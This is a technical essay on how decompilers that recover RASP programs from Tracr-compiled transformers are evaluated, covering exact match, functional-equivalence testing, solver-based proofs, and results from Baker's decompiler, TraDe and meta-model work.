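*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 RASP programs for Tracr that perform recognisable tasks, such as sorting a sequence, checking whether it is a palindrome, or replacing each number with the next prime. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that randomly generated programs are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. Their objection deserves some weight because Thurnherr had also co-written one of the two generators.

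They first asked GPT-4 to write the 121 programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest by hand. In a later test on 101 of the tasks, the best language model solved 57 with 20 example programs in the prompt and up to five attempts per task. The same model solved 96% of the tasks in Python, so the difficulty came mainly from RASP. Newer models may do better, but in 2024 this was not a practical way to produce half a million programs.

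Each program had to compile and run without errors, pass Tracr's validator, and give the same outputs as a Python version of the task on 1,000 inputs. The compiled network then had to pass the same 1,000 tests. Most programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP elements, counting `tokens` and `indices`, but the longest has 43, far more than the random datasets allow.

A decompiler may also be unable to produce a short, purposeful program. Checking whether each number is prime takes a single Map whose function tests for primality. Baker's decompiler can only use functions from a fixed list of basic arithmetic, comparisons and logic, so it could not produce this Map even if it recovered the network's lookup table perfectly.

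Programs written for a purpose can also compute the same function. Three of the 121 task descriptions appear to specify the histogram in different words, and rounding each element to the nearest integer changes nothing if the inputs are whole numbers. Always answering with the histogram would still score only about 3/121 = 2.5%. Sometimes experimenters create this overlap deliberately, as Sun and Toneva did by writing six procedures for one task. They then know which programs share a function and how their methods differ, whereas with a random dataset they have to find out afterwards.

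TracrBench's main weakness is its size. With 121 programs, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a test set of 1,000. Thurnherr and Scheurer consider it too small for developing new methods and recommend it only for testing them. A decompiler could still be trained on random programs and then tested on both random programs and TracrBench's purposeful ones. A much lower score on the purposeful programs would suggest that the decompiler had adapted to the generator that made its training programs.

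## How exact reproduction and functional equivalence are measured

An experimenter can measure exact reproduction by comparing the text of the recovered program with that of the source program. To measure functional equivalence, the experimenter can either run both programs on chosen inputs and compare the outputs, or prove that the outputs match on all inputs.

### Token accuracy and whole-program accuracy

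Thurnherr and Riesen write each line of a program as four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs, with empty tokens for unused inputs. Baker adds a fifth token for the name of the line's result. Token accuracy is the share of positions where the extracted and original programs have the same token, and whole-program accuracy is the share of test programs with every token correct.

Token accuracy and whole-program accuracy can differ widely, because a single wrong token makes the whole program count as wrong. If each token is independently correct with probability a, a program of L tokens is entirely correct with probability a^L. Thurnherr and Riesen's programs have between 20 and 48 tokens. At a token accuracy of 95%, the formula gives 36% for the shortest programs and 9% for the longest. Real errors probably cluster in the harder programs, so more programs would be error-free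 than the formula predicts. Still, two whole-program accuracies are comparable only if the test programs have similar lengths.

Token accuracy gives partial credit, but some tokens are much easier to predict than others. The operation determines which tokens are empty. In Baker's examples, the results are named v1, v2, v3 and so on in order, so a decompiler can predict the fifth token of a line without looking at the weights. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful program. Baker lists an output with 98% of its tokens correct that used a wrong variable, which can change what a program computes. Thurnherr and Riesen themselves say it is unclear how useful token accuracy is in practice, although they think a mostly correct program could still show how information flows through the network.

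The score also depends on which preceding tokens the decompiler is given. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler predicts each token from the weights and the tokens before it. In one mode, the preceding tokens come from the source program, so an early mistake cannot affect later predictions. In the other, they come from the decompiler's own output, which is the only option when the source program is unknown. Whole-program accuracy should be the same in both modes if the decompiler always picks its most likely token, because a decompiler that makes no mistakes produces the same preceding tokens as the source program. Thurnherr and Riesen report 30% in the first mode and 26% in the second, so the two runs may have differed in some other way, such as random sampling.

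### Reordered and missing lines

Position-by-position scoring penalises harmless reorderings in other languages as well as in RASP. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into the database language SQL, gives an example of two queries that fail exact match only because they list the same two conditions in a different order.

In RASP, reordering lines also affects lines that stay in place. If the two Selects in the five-line histogram program swap places, they also swap the names v1 and v2, so the names in the two SelectorWidths change too. Four of the 20 tokens change, although the computation is the same. If a line moves further, every line it passes shifts by one position.

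Baker's canonical order (by depth, then alphabetically) removes these differences when both programs contain the same operations. Baker also sorts the inputs within a line, putting functions first, then tests, then variables, alphabetically within each group. This gives a + b and b + a the same form. Taken literally, the rule also gives a − b and b − a the same form, which is wrong because they are different functions. Sorting the inputs is safe only for operations where their order has no effect.

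A missing line still causes problems. The following table shows the seven-line example program from the previous section in canonical order, next to a recovered program that is correct except for a missing Map.

| Line | Source program | Recovered program | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map, x + 1, indices, empty | Select, <, tokens, indices | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | Select, <, tokens, indices | Select, ==, tokens, tokens | 2 of 4 |
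| 3 | Select, ==, tokens, tokens | SelectorWidth, v1, empty, empty | 0 of 4 |
| 4 | SelectorWidth, v2, empty, empty | SelectorWidth, v2, empty, empty | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | SelectorWidth, v3, empty, empty | SequenceMap, minus, v4, indices | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | SequenceMap, minus, v5, v1 | SequenceMap, plus, v3, v5 | 1 of 4 |
| 7 | SequenceMap, plus, v4, v6 | (no line) | 0 of 4 |

The recovered program contains six of the seven operations, but its token accuracy is only 25% (7 of 28 tokens). Even the match in line 4 is accidental, because v2 is a different selector in each program. Pairing each recovered line with its counterpart and renaming the variables accordingly would raise the accuracy to 82% (23 of 28).

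Baker acknowledges this problem but rejects trying every pairing of lines because there are too many. Trying them all is unnecessary if the penalty for pairing any two lines is known in advance. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, then finds the pairing with the lowest total penalty in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the number of lines. The penalties aren't really known in advance here, because variable names depend on the pairing. But even a rough version that ignores variable names would distinguish a program with one missing line from a program that is wrong throughout.

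### Tests on sampled inputs

The usual test for functional equivalence runs both programs on random inputs. Unlike a single difference, agreement on all of these inputs does not settle the question. If the programs differ on a share e of the inputs, each random test misses the difference with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs with different outputs | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
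|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If two programs agree on 1,000 random inputs, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that they differ on less than about 0.3% of inputs. This limit comes from solving (1 − e)^1000 = 0.05, where e is the fraction of inputs on which the programs differ. For n tests, the limit is roughly 3/n.

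The share e depends on how the experimenter draws the inputs. For example, a second version of the histogram program might replace every count above 4 with 4. With five possible tokens and lengths from one to five, there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 inputs, and the two programs differ only on the five that repeat one token five times. If every input is equally likely, 1,000 tests miss the difference 28% of the time. If the experimenter first picks a length at random and then fills in the tokens, long inputs are rarer, and 1,000 tests miss the difference 73% of the time.

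Running both programs on all 3,905 inputs shows definitively whether they agree on those inputs, and takes about four times as long as running 1,000 tests. With lengths up to ten, there would be about 12 million inputs, which is still manageable for small programs.

Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of words to test. The original histogram program and the capped version only check whether tokens are equal, so replacing a letter throughout a word with one not already in it doesn't change their output. One test word is therefore enough for each pattern of repetition, such as "aab" for all three-letter words whose first two letters match and whose third differs. For lengths up to five there are 1 + 2 + 5 + 15 + 52 = 75 patterns, which also cover the 12 million words of those lengths over the full alphabet.

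Thurnherr and Riesen don't specify which inputs, or how many, they used to test the recovered programs. Since their networks have a small input space, they might have been able to test every input.

### Evidence from program synthesis

Researchers in program synthesis have long compared the two criteria. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write programs in Karel, an educational language for moving a robot around a grid. The network received five pairs of input and output grids, and the researchers kept a sixth pair for testing. Many programs can fit the same examples, which Bunel and colleagues call program aliasing. Ordinary supervised training rewards only the dataset's program for each task, so they then used reinforcement learning to reward any program that gave the right output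 on all six pairs.

| Training | Correct on all six pairs | Identical to the source program |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 71.91% | 39.94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.72% | 8.21% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding the best of several candidates | 76.20% | 31.25% |

The first kind of reinforcement learning made the network far worse at exact match, but its programs worked slightly more often. Bunel and colleagues noticed that the network's most likely programs were often variants of one another with useless steps added or removed, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. This probably explains part of the drop in exact matches. With only 10,000 training examples instead of a million, however, the same method roughly doubled both scores.

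A program that is wrong on 10% of random grids passes six random tests 53% of the time. Bunel and colleagues chose their six grids so that together they trigger every conditional in the source program, which makes the test stronger than random sampling. But a recovered program may contain other conditionals that none of the six grids trigger.

Later work kept both measures. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) reports exact match alongside correctness on the given and held-out examples. In one experiment with list-processing programs, *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022) reports 20.07% exact matches and 52.03% functional equivalence. For Karel, the experimenters used exact match to choose which version of the model to keep, because measuring functional equivalence took too much computation. Bunel and colleagues' results suggest that this can select the wrong version.

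### Evidence from text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL systems have a similar problem, because a query can be right on one database and wrong on another. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020), Zhong, Yu and Klein rank the criteria from strictest to loosest. An exact match implies equivalence on every database, which implies the same results on any set of test databases, which implies the same result on each database in the set. For decompilers, this means the true share of functionally equivalent programs lies between the exact-match score and the score on tests, which are 26% and 73% for Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler.

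Zhong and colleagues choose test databases that are likely to reveal mistakes in a query. They make small changes to the reference query, such as replacing ≥ with >, changing 34 to 35 or dropping a condition, which gives 94 "neighbour" queries on average. They then generate 1,000 random databases for each database structure and keep those that separate the reference from a new neighbour, meaning that the two queries return different results. The original test databases failed to separate about 5% of the neighbours. The 1,000 random ones failed on less than 1%, and most of those neighbours were in fact equivalent to the reference. An average of 42 databases per query was enough to separate the same neighbours as the full 1,000. Running the reference queries on all the selected databases took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with about one minute for the original databases.

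They used these test suites to check two common measures on predictions from 21 systems. The first, exact set match, compares the clauses of two queries without regard to order, much as a canonical order removes ordering differences between RASP programs. It wrongly rejected 2.6% of predictions on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. The second, execution on a single database, wrongly accepted 6.5% on average and 11.0% among the most complex queries. Zhong and colleagues also examined by hand 100 predictions that exact set match had rejected and the test suites had accepted, and all 100 were correct.

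The errors can be much larger for systems that write in a different style. In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) evaluated systems based on large language models, some without further training on SQL tasks, and found false negative rates of up to 28.9% for exact set match and false positive rates of up to 23.0% for execution. They attribute the problem partly to the models without such training, which write queries in more varied ways. For program extraction, this suggests that exact match favours a decompiler trained on programs from the same generator as the test set. A general-purpose language model could recover the right computation just as often and still score lower.

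Zhong and colleagues' method should also work for RASP, where neighbours can be made by changing < to ≤ or dropping a Map. They note that their tests cover the parts of the reference query but may miss parts of the predicted query. A RASP version could avoid this by generating neighbours of both the reference program and the predicted one.

### Proofs of equivalence

Random tests find rare differences only by luck, but a solver can search for them directly. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He et al., 2025) does this for SQL queries. It encodes both queries and a database with unknown entries as logical constraints, and adds the constraint that the queries' results differ. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist, then searches for such a database with at most K rows per table. For example, if one query selects numbers above 1 and the other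 selects numbers above 2, the solver finds a database containing 2, which only the first query returns. If the constraints have no solution, the queries agree on every database within the row limit.

The same approach could work for RASP, with one unknown for each input position and constraints for each line. Given the histogram program and its capped version, a solver would find a word on which they differ, such as "lllll". If inputs were limited to four letters in length, it would correctly prove the two programs equivalent within that limit.

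With K = 5, Klopfenstein and colleagues gave the solver up to 600 seconds per pair of queries, but it found counterexamples in less than four seconds on average. It could handle 94% to 97% of the relevant pairs. Because the constraints sometimes only approximate SQL, the researchers also checked each counterexample by running both queries on it, and more than 93% were genuine. Raising K from 1 to 2 exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond 3 added few.

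Ten leading systems on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, had accuracy 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower when a solver checked their queries for equivalence than with the official test on one database. Even the lower scores may be too high, because a query still passes if the solver runs out of time or does not support one of the query's operations.

Many of the differences came from mistakes in the reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but disagreed with the reference on some other database. Klopfenstein and colleagues attributed 31 of these cases to errors in the reference query, three to ambiguous questions and two to the systems. Compiled networks largely avoid this problem because Tracr builds the network from the source program, which makes that program the right reference whatever it computes.

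*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) describes SpotIt+, a newer version of the method that lets users restrict the search to databases that satisfy chosen constraints. The paper also warns that a limited check doesn't guarantee equivalence beyond its limits, even when it uses a solver. Likewise, a search through short words could not have shown that the two histogram programs agree at every length.

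Rewriting rules are a less demanding way to prove equivalence. Ascoli and colleagues convert queries into a standard form before comparing them, using rules that may hold only under certain conditions. For example, counting the dogs in a table gives the same result as counting their ID numbers only if no ID is missing, a condition that can be checked in the database's definition. They report false positive rates of at most 0.3% and false negative rates of at most 2.7%. A similar rule for RASP could treat abs(x) and "x if x > 0 else 0" as the same whenever x comes from a SelectorWidth. Rules cannot prove every equivalence, so two programs that still don't match after rewriting may be equivalent.

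### The choice of domain

A small change to the domain can reverse the result of any of these methods. Suppose one program returns 1 if a word contains a repeated letter and 0 otherwise, and another always returns 1. If the vocabulary is the letters h, e, l and o, the two programs agree on all 1,024 five-letter words, because five letters drawn from four must include a repeat. They disagree on the 24 of 256 four-letter words that have no repeated letter, such as "helo". If the vocabulary gains a fifth letter, they also disagree on 120 of the 3,125 five-letter words.

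Longer inputs can also expose a difference, as with the capped histogram. But testing a recovered program on inputs longer than those Tracr compiled the network to handle would measure how well the decompiler guessed the programmer's intention, rather than how well the program matches what the network computes.

A domain can also be too large. Zhong and colleagues describe a basketball database that records the scores and whether team A won. "Team A won" and "team A scored more" should select the same games, but a random database may contain games that team A won with fewer points. The test then rejects a query that is right for every real game. Similarly, if a network only receives lists without repeated numbers, a test with repeated numbers could reject a program for handling ties differently from the network.

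Equivalence tests should use only possible inputs. *SQLoom* (2026) looks for databases on which two queries return different results, by duplicating rows and trying values close to the constants in the queries. It keeps only databases that satisfy the original rules about keys, data types and missing values. These rules wouldn't exclude basketball records in which the scores and wins contradict each other, unless someone wrote down how the two are related. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend that dataset builders specify how to generate valid databases. For program extraction, the equivalent would be to publish the procedure for generating test inputs along with the score.

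### Undefined outputs and rounding

The experimenter also has to decide when two outputs count as the same. In RASP, an Aggregate may have to average a sequence over no positions. One program might return 0 in this case and another an undefined value. The strictest convention treats "undefined" as a separate output that matches only itself. Leaving out inputs with undefined outputs is more lenient, but two programs that differ only on those inputs may then pass.

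Text-to-SQL researchers differ on when two queries count as equivalent. Zhong and colleagues assign a special value to queries that never finish, and in practice they apply it to any query that exceeds a time limit. Two slow queries can therefore match without producing any result. Klopfenstein and colleagues ignore counterexamples in which one query returns an empty result and the other a missing value. BIRD's official test ignores row order and duplicate rows, so it accepts some queries that a stricter comparison would reject.

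Comparing numerical outputs requires a tolerance, because computers round fractions such as 1/3 and a compiled network may only approximate a function. Two outputs usually count as equal if they differ by at most some small number. This kind of equality isn't transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 0.500 matches 0.508 and 0.508 matches 0.516, but 0.500 doesn't match 0.516. A recovered program and the source program can therefore both match the network without matching each other.

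For small domains, the tolerance can be based on the program's possible outputs. If a program averages whole numbers over at most five positions, its outputs are fractions with denominators from 1 to 5. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/20 apart, as 1/4 and 1/5 are, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows for rounding without confusing them. If the program then tests whether the average is greater than 1/3, however, a tiny rounding error can change the final output from 0 to 1, and no reasonable tolerance would allow a difference that large.

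## Decompilers tested on random programs with a known source

Baker trained a neural network to read the weights of a compiled network and write its RASP program, and Thurnherr and Riesen did the same in a separate project. Every test network came from a known source program, so both projects could have compared the recovered programs with their sources by text and by function. Baker compared only the text. Thurnherr and Riesen compared both, and their decompiler, TraDe, scored very differently on the two.

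### Baker's decompiler

Baker's decompiler has the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but Baker trained it from scratch on weights instead of text. He cuts a compiled network's matrices into blocks of up to 512 numbers and labels each block with the type of matrix it came from. The decompiler reads all the blocks, then writes up to 15 program lines in a single pass. For each line it picks an operation, three inputs and a name for the result, without access to the tokens it picked for earlier lines.

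The best version has 774 million parameters and was trained on the larger dataset of about 900,000 pairs. On programs outside its training data, it got 73.04% of tokens right but almost no complete programs. The thesis gives the whole-program accuracy as 0.3% in one place and 0.4% in two others. Even on the training programs, whole-program accuracy was only about 10%. The main difficulty seems more likely to be reading the weights than handling the notation, because a separate transformer that Baker trained to compress programs and write them out again reached 94% accuracy.

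Baker describes the mistakes in a sample of 12 outputs, of which these six show the range:

| Tokens correct | Mistakes in the recovered program |
|---|---|
| 98% | Wrong variables |
| 90% | Wrong functions, and the inputs of a Select in the wrong order |
| 80% | Wrong functions, and a Map in place of a SequenceMap |
| 60% | A missing Map |
| 50% | One extra Map, and a single Map in place of four |
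| 35% | A Map in place of a Select, an extra Select, an extra Map, and a missing SequenceMap and SelectorWidth |

Five of the 12 outputs have at least 90% of their tokens right, and their mistakes are only in functions, variables and the order of inputs. The other seven score between 35% and 80%, and in each the decompiler missed a Map or SequenceMap, added one, or confused one with another operation. The output that scores 60% has only one mistake, a missing Map, which shifts all the lines after it.

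Maps are hard to find because Tracr joins MLPs that can run at the same time. Baker treats an Aggregate as an attention head followed by an MLP, so a Map at the same depth ends up in one large matrix with the Aggregate's MLP. In an output that Baker calls typical, the decompiler missed three Maps of this kind.

When the decompiler finds a Map, it often picks the wrong function, since many functions on Baker's list have similar lookup tables. The tables for x < 3 and x ≤ 3, for instance, differ only at x = 3. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, because the list includes both multiplication and "and", which give the same results when all values are 0 or 1.

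Baker did not run the recovered programs to count how many were equivalent. He was interested in which operations the weights carry out, line by line, rather than in the network's outputs themselves. Training also needed a score that changes smoothly with the decompiler's own weights, so that gradient descent could improve it. Token probabilities provide such a score, but comparing program outputs does not.

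Neither reason rules out a functional test after training, but the results would have been hard to interpret because so many of Baker's random programs return a constant. Some outputs would also have failed to run, because the decompiler occasionally gives an operation a variable of the wrong type. Without such a test, the share of equivalent programs is unknown, but it must be at least the 0.3% or 0.4% that are identical to their sources.

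### Compressed and distilled networks

Baker also tried two kinds of network that are closer to trained ones. A compressed network keeps Tracr's attention heads and MLPs but has a residual stream of half the width. A single trained matrix translates between the full and the compressed stream, and Baker multiplies it into the other weights so that the decompiler receives ordinary matrices. A distilled network has the same shape, but all its weights start out random and training sets every one of them. (Baker calls these "natural" networks.)

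In both cases the compiled network acts as a teacher. Training lowers the loss

L = L_out + Σ_i (h_i − ĥ_i)²,

where h_i is the output of layer i in the compiled network, ĥ_i is the output of the same layer in the new network, and L_out measures how far apart their final answers are.

The two terms prevent different failures. Baker first left out L_out, assuming that a network with the right internal outputs would also give the right answers. The compressed networks agreed with their teachers on only about 70% of outputs on average, and many agreed on none. The matrix had discarded the dimensions that hold the final result, because no later layer reads them. Adding L_out raised agreement to 97.8%.

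Matching outputs alone isn't enough either, because a network can reproduce a constant output without implementing the source program's operations. Training on such networks would have rewarded the decompiler for reporting operations that the weights don't contain.

Baker therefore required a loss of at most 0.05, in addition to the 90% agreement mentioned earlier. This is fairly strict, since the average loss for his final training method was 0.31. The 90% limit, which Baker calls arbitrary, allows an accepted network to give a different answer from its source program on nearly 10% of inputs. When the two differ, a decompiler that reproduces the source program exactly returns a program that is not functionally equivalent to the network.

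Baker trained a separate decompiler for each kind of network:

| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the dataset | about 900,000 | 150,000 | 71,000 |
| Parameters of the decompiler | 774 million | 377 million | 377 million |
| Token accuracy | 73.04% | 66.38% | 60.18% |
| Programs with over 50% of tokens correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |
| Programs with over 70% correct | 58.41% | 38% | 8.4% |
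| Programs with over 90% correct | 13.27% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole-program accuracy | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The scores fall as the networks become more realistic, but the datasets and decompilers also get smaller. Compressing one network took about eight minutes, so a dataset as large as the first was impractical. The decompiler for compressed networks also memorised its training examples, and Baker suspects this is because the trained matrix adds noise that makes every network recognisable. He couldn't tell how much of the drop in scores came from compression rather than from memorisation or some flaw in the dataset.

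Baker considers 60.18% impressive for networks trained from random weights, and concludes that transformers repeatedly develop the same basic components. About 80% of the programs recovered from distilled networks have between 50% and 70% of their tokens right, and almost none have more than 80%. This gives some reason for doubt, because a decompiler that had learned what a typical random program looks like, but could read little from the weights, might produce a similar distribution of scores. If the results are always named v1, v2, v3 and so on, it would get a fifth of the tokens right from those names alone.

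Baker could have checked this by giving the decompiler the weights of one program and scoring its answer against a different program. If the score had stayed near 60%, the weights would have contributed very little.

The distilled networks also differ from ordinary trained networks in that their training rewarded them for copying the layer outputs of a Tracr network.

### TraDe and its two scoring modes

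Thurnherr and Riesen adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, for TraDe. In Whisper, an encoder processes the input, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to write text one token at a time. TraDe's encoder receives each of a compiled network's 8 to 42 weight matrices as one long token, together with the matrix's shape, role and place in the network. The decoder then writes the program, choosing each token from 32 options.

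They scored TraDe on 1,000 newly generated programs in two modes, which differ in the tokens that the decoder sees before each choice:

| | Preceding tokens from the source program | Preceding tokens from TraDe's own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the source program | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports "more than 30%" exact reproductions from the first mode and "more than 70%" equivalent programs from the second. Because the first mode needs the source program, the figures to compare are the second mode's 26% exact reproductions and 73% equivalent programs.

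TraDe writes far more working programs when it has to rely on its own earlier choices. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that this is because it can then act consistently with those choices. The five-line histogram program shows how this could happen. Its two Selects are independent, so a decompiler can write either first, and it might prefer the opposite order to the source program's.

| Line | Source program | Written with source tokens supplied | Written from its own output |
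|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Select, != | Select, True | Select, True |
| v2 | Select, True | Select, True | Select, != |
| v3 | SelectorWidth of v1 | SelectorWidth of v1 | SelectorWidth of v1 |
| v4 | SelectorWidth of v2 | SelectorWidth of v2 | SelectorWidth of v2 |
| v5 | v4 − v3 | v4 − v3 | v3 − v4 |
| Output on "hello" | [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] |
| Tokens correct | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

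In the middle column, the decompiler writes the "True" Select first. The experimenter then replaces it with the source program's "!=", which leaves the "True" Select missing, so the decompiler writes it again. The recovered program therefore subtracts the length from itself. In the last column, the decompiler continues from its own first line, adds the other Select and swaps the two variables in the subtraction. This program has more wrong tokens than the one in the middle column, but it works.

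The same effect can produce programs that don't compile. If the two independent lines are a Select and a Map, the decompiler may write the Map twice. A later SelectorWidth then receives a sequence instead of a selector, which is an error.

The higher compile rate accounts for a good part of the difference between the modes. In the first mode, 60% of programs compile and 41% are equivalent to their source, so 68% of the programs that compile are equivalent. If that share had stayed the same while the compile rate rose to 91%, equivalence would have reached about 62%. It reached 73% in the second mode, and the other 11 points come from the rise in the share of compiling programs that are equivalent, from 68% to 80%.

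Exact reproduction can't benefit this way, because a program with reordered lines fails in either mode. The drop from 30% to 26% may come from random sampling.

### The 47 points between the two scores

Of the decompiled programs, 73% are functionally equivalent to their sources and 26% are exact copies. Exact copies always pass a functional test, so at least 47% of all the programs are equivalent to their sources but differ from them in the text. This is nearly two thirds of the programs that aren't exact copies. Another 9% of all the programs don't compile, and 18% compile but compute a different function.

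The 47 points can include programs with reordered lines, programs with an interchangeable function such as abs(x), and ones that reach the same outputs through a different computation. According to Thurnherr, who gives no counts, the equivalent programs differ from their sources mostly in the order of operations or the choice of functions.

Line order alone could account for many of the differences. Baker puts every program into a canonical order before scoring, but Thurnherr and Riesen mention no such step, and their generator writes lines in the order it draws them. Their generator can produce the seven-line example program from the section on generators in 12 different orders. The two lines from phase 0 can come in either order, the next four lines form two independent chains of two that can interleave in six ways, and the last line is fixed.

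If the 12 orders were equally likely and the weights showed no trace of the order, even a perfect decompiler could be expected to pick the right one only 8% of the time. (The weights might contain such a trace, because Tracr arranges the residual stream by variable names, and these may follow the order of the lines.)

The average over real programs must be well above 8%, or TraDe could not have reached 26%. But an unknown part of the remaining 74% may have been impossible for any decompiler to recover. Sorting the lines of both programs before comparing them would remove this problem with very little work.

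Many random programs return an undefined value at every position, and Thurnherr first suspected that these trivial programs accounted for the programs that were equivalent but not identical. After some investigation, he concluded that TraDe also recovers more complex functions. But he was looking at the 11-point gap between 30% and 41% in the first mode, and he doesn't say how many of those programs were trivial. The proportion could be different in the second mode's 47-point gap. Scoring TraDe only on programs whose output depends on the input would show how well it recovers nontrivial ones.

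Thurnherr and Riesen also don't say how many inputs this test used. I doubt this matters much for the 73%, given how few possible inputs the networks have.

A functionally equivalent program may still be hard to understand. Thurnherr and Riesen say a person can need several minutes to work out what one of their 5- to 12-line programs does, and that it would be wrong to call the programs human-readable.

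### Comparing the two decompilers

Exact reproduction is the only measure available for both decompilers. TraDe's rate is 26%, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for Baker's. TraDe also used less data and a much smaller network. It has roughly 30 million parameters, based on the dimensions that Thurnherr and Riesen report, while Baker's has 774 million.

But Baker's task was harder. His programs can have up to 15 lines, and his decompiler chooses each input from 48 functions, tests and other options plus the program's variables, while TraDe has 32 options in total. A rough calculation suggests that length alone doesn't explain the difference. If TraDe's 26% success rate applied to programs of 34 tokens, the middle of its range, and every token were equally difficult, its rate would be about 9% for programs of 60 tokens, which is 15 lines in TraDe's format.

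Another likely cause is that Baker's decompiler writes all its lines at once. Baker expected that feeding earlier tokens back into the decompiler would help, but ran out of time to test it. TraDe's first mode supplies correct tokens that Baker's decompiler never sees, so its results can't replace that experiment. The same difference makes it misleading to compare the shares of programs with at least 90% of tokens right, which are about 85% for TraDe in that mode and 13% for Baker. Separating these causes would require training both designs on the same programs.

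TraDe is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen note that this alone would rule out applying it to large modern transformers unless the ratio falls considerably.

### Meta-models and later work

Baker calls his decompiler a meta-model, a network that takes another network's parameters as input. Lauro Langosco, one of his supervisors, pursued the same idea with several colleagues, including in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024). Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024) reports that Langosco's group used meta-models to generate RASP from Tracr's compiled networks and to find backdoors in image classifiers. Atkinson's summary gives neither a criterion nor a score for the RASP programs, so we can't use it to rank them against Baker's or TraDe's.

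A backdoor makes a network misbehave whenever the input contains a trigger that an attacker has chosen. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues) trained a meta-model on about 4,000 image classifiers, some with backdoors and some without, and reports a detection rate above 99%. A yes-or-no answer is much easier to score than a program, because two different answers can't both be right, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

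Thurnherr and Riesen also suggest backdoor detection as a smaller task for a future decompiler. This task may only require detecting one unusual feature of the weights, so a high score would not show that a meta-model can recover programs.

Atkinson tested this worry about what a meta-model picks up from the weights. He retrained part of an image classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and trained a meta-model to name the object from the new weights. At first, the meta-model's ten best guesses included the right object 47% of the time.

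Part of the difficulty was that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's behaviour. When Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data, the figure rose to 86.2%, and the first guess was right 71.3% of the time. Baker had expected reordering to improve his decompiler greatly, but knew of no way to do it for transformers.

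Atkinson then moved neurons without moving their connections. This destroys what the network computes but leaves the overall statistics of its weights much the same. The meta-model did worse on these scrambled networks, but still far better than chance. It had evidently learned something about the networks' behaviour, but it also relied on superficial properties of the weights.

A similar test would be useful for TraDe and for Baker's decompilers. If a decompiler still returns the source program after someone scrambles the compiled network, it can't have worked out the program from the computation alone, because the scrambled network no longer carries out that program. An exact match on the intact network would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

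Another of Atkinson's experiments gives an idea of how much data meta-models need. He trained small networks to recognise either all strings made up only of the letter "a" or just those of even length, and a meta-model had to tell from the weights which rule a network had learned. The meta-model needed to train on more than 100,000 networks to do this well. Baker had fewer networks, 71,000 distilled ones, and his decompiler had to write whole programs rather than choose between two rules.

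Some later projects use smaller sets of RASP programs, for testing instead of training. Besides the 121 programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer collected, Sun and Toneva list a set from 2024 with 86 programs and their compiled transformers. Neither is large enough to train a decompiler like TraDe. *Meta-Models (2024)* reads a language model's activations (the internal values that arise while it processes an input) instead of its weights. Its answers are in natural language, so neither exact reproduction nor functional equivalence applies to them directly. Huang and colleagues keep RASP as the output language but start from trained transformers, which have no known source program.

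## Programs extracted from trained transformers

Exact reproduction is undefined for trained networks, but functional equivalence can still be defined by using the network itself in place of the source program. The recovered program should then give the same output as the network on every input in the domain, including those where the network is wrong. If a network trained to sort numbers in ascending order puts 14 before 9 in some list, a faithful program should make the same mistake on that list.

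Huang and colleagues compare the program with the network using match accuracy, the share of inputs on which both make the same predictions. They separately report task accuracy, the share of inputs that the program answers correctly. Unlike Baker or Thurnherr and Riesen, they don't train a second network to write programs, so they need no dataset of random programs. They rewrite the weights as a very long program, then remove as much of it as they can without changing the predictions much.

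### Rewriting the weights

The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect that stays close to what a transformer computes. Each program starts from `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the token and the position. Selectors contain real-valued scores instead of 1s and 0s, and Aggregate applies a softmax to them. Element-wise operations represent MLPs and can apply any function. Project lines turn variables into scores for the possible next tokens, and the program adds these scores to make its prediction.

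An attention head in the first layer becomes several D-RASP lines. The residual stream at position i starts as x_i = E t_i + P p_i, where t_i and p_i are the one-hot vectors for token and position, and E and P are the network's embedding matrices. If W is the head's W_QK matrix, the score that position i gives to position j is

x_iᵀ W x_j = t_iᵀ(EᵀWE)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀWP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀWE)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀWP)p_j.

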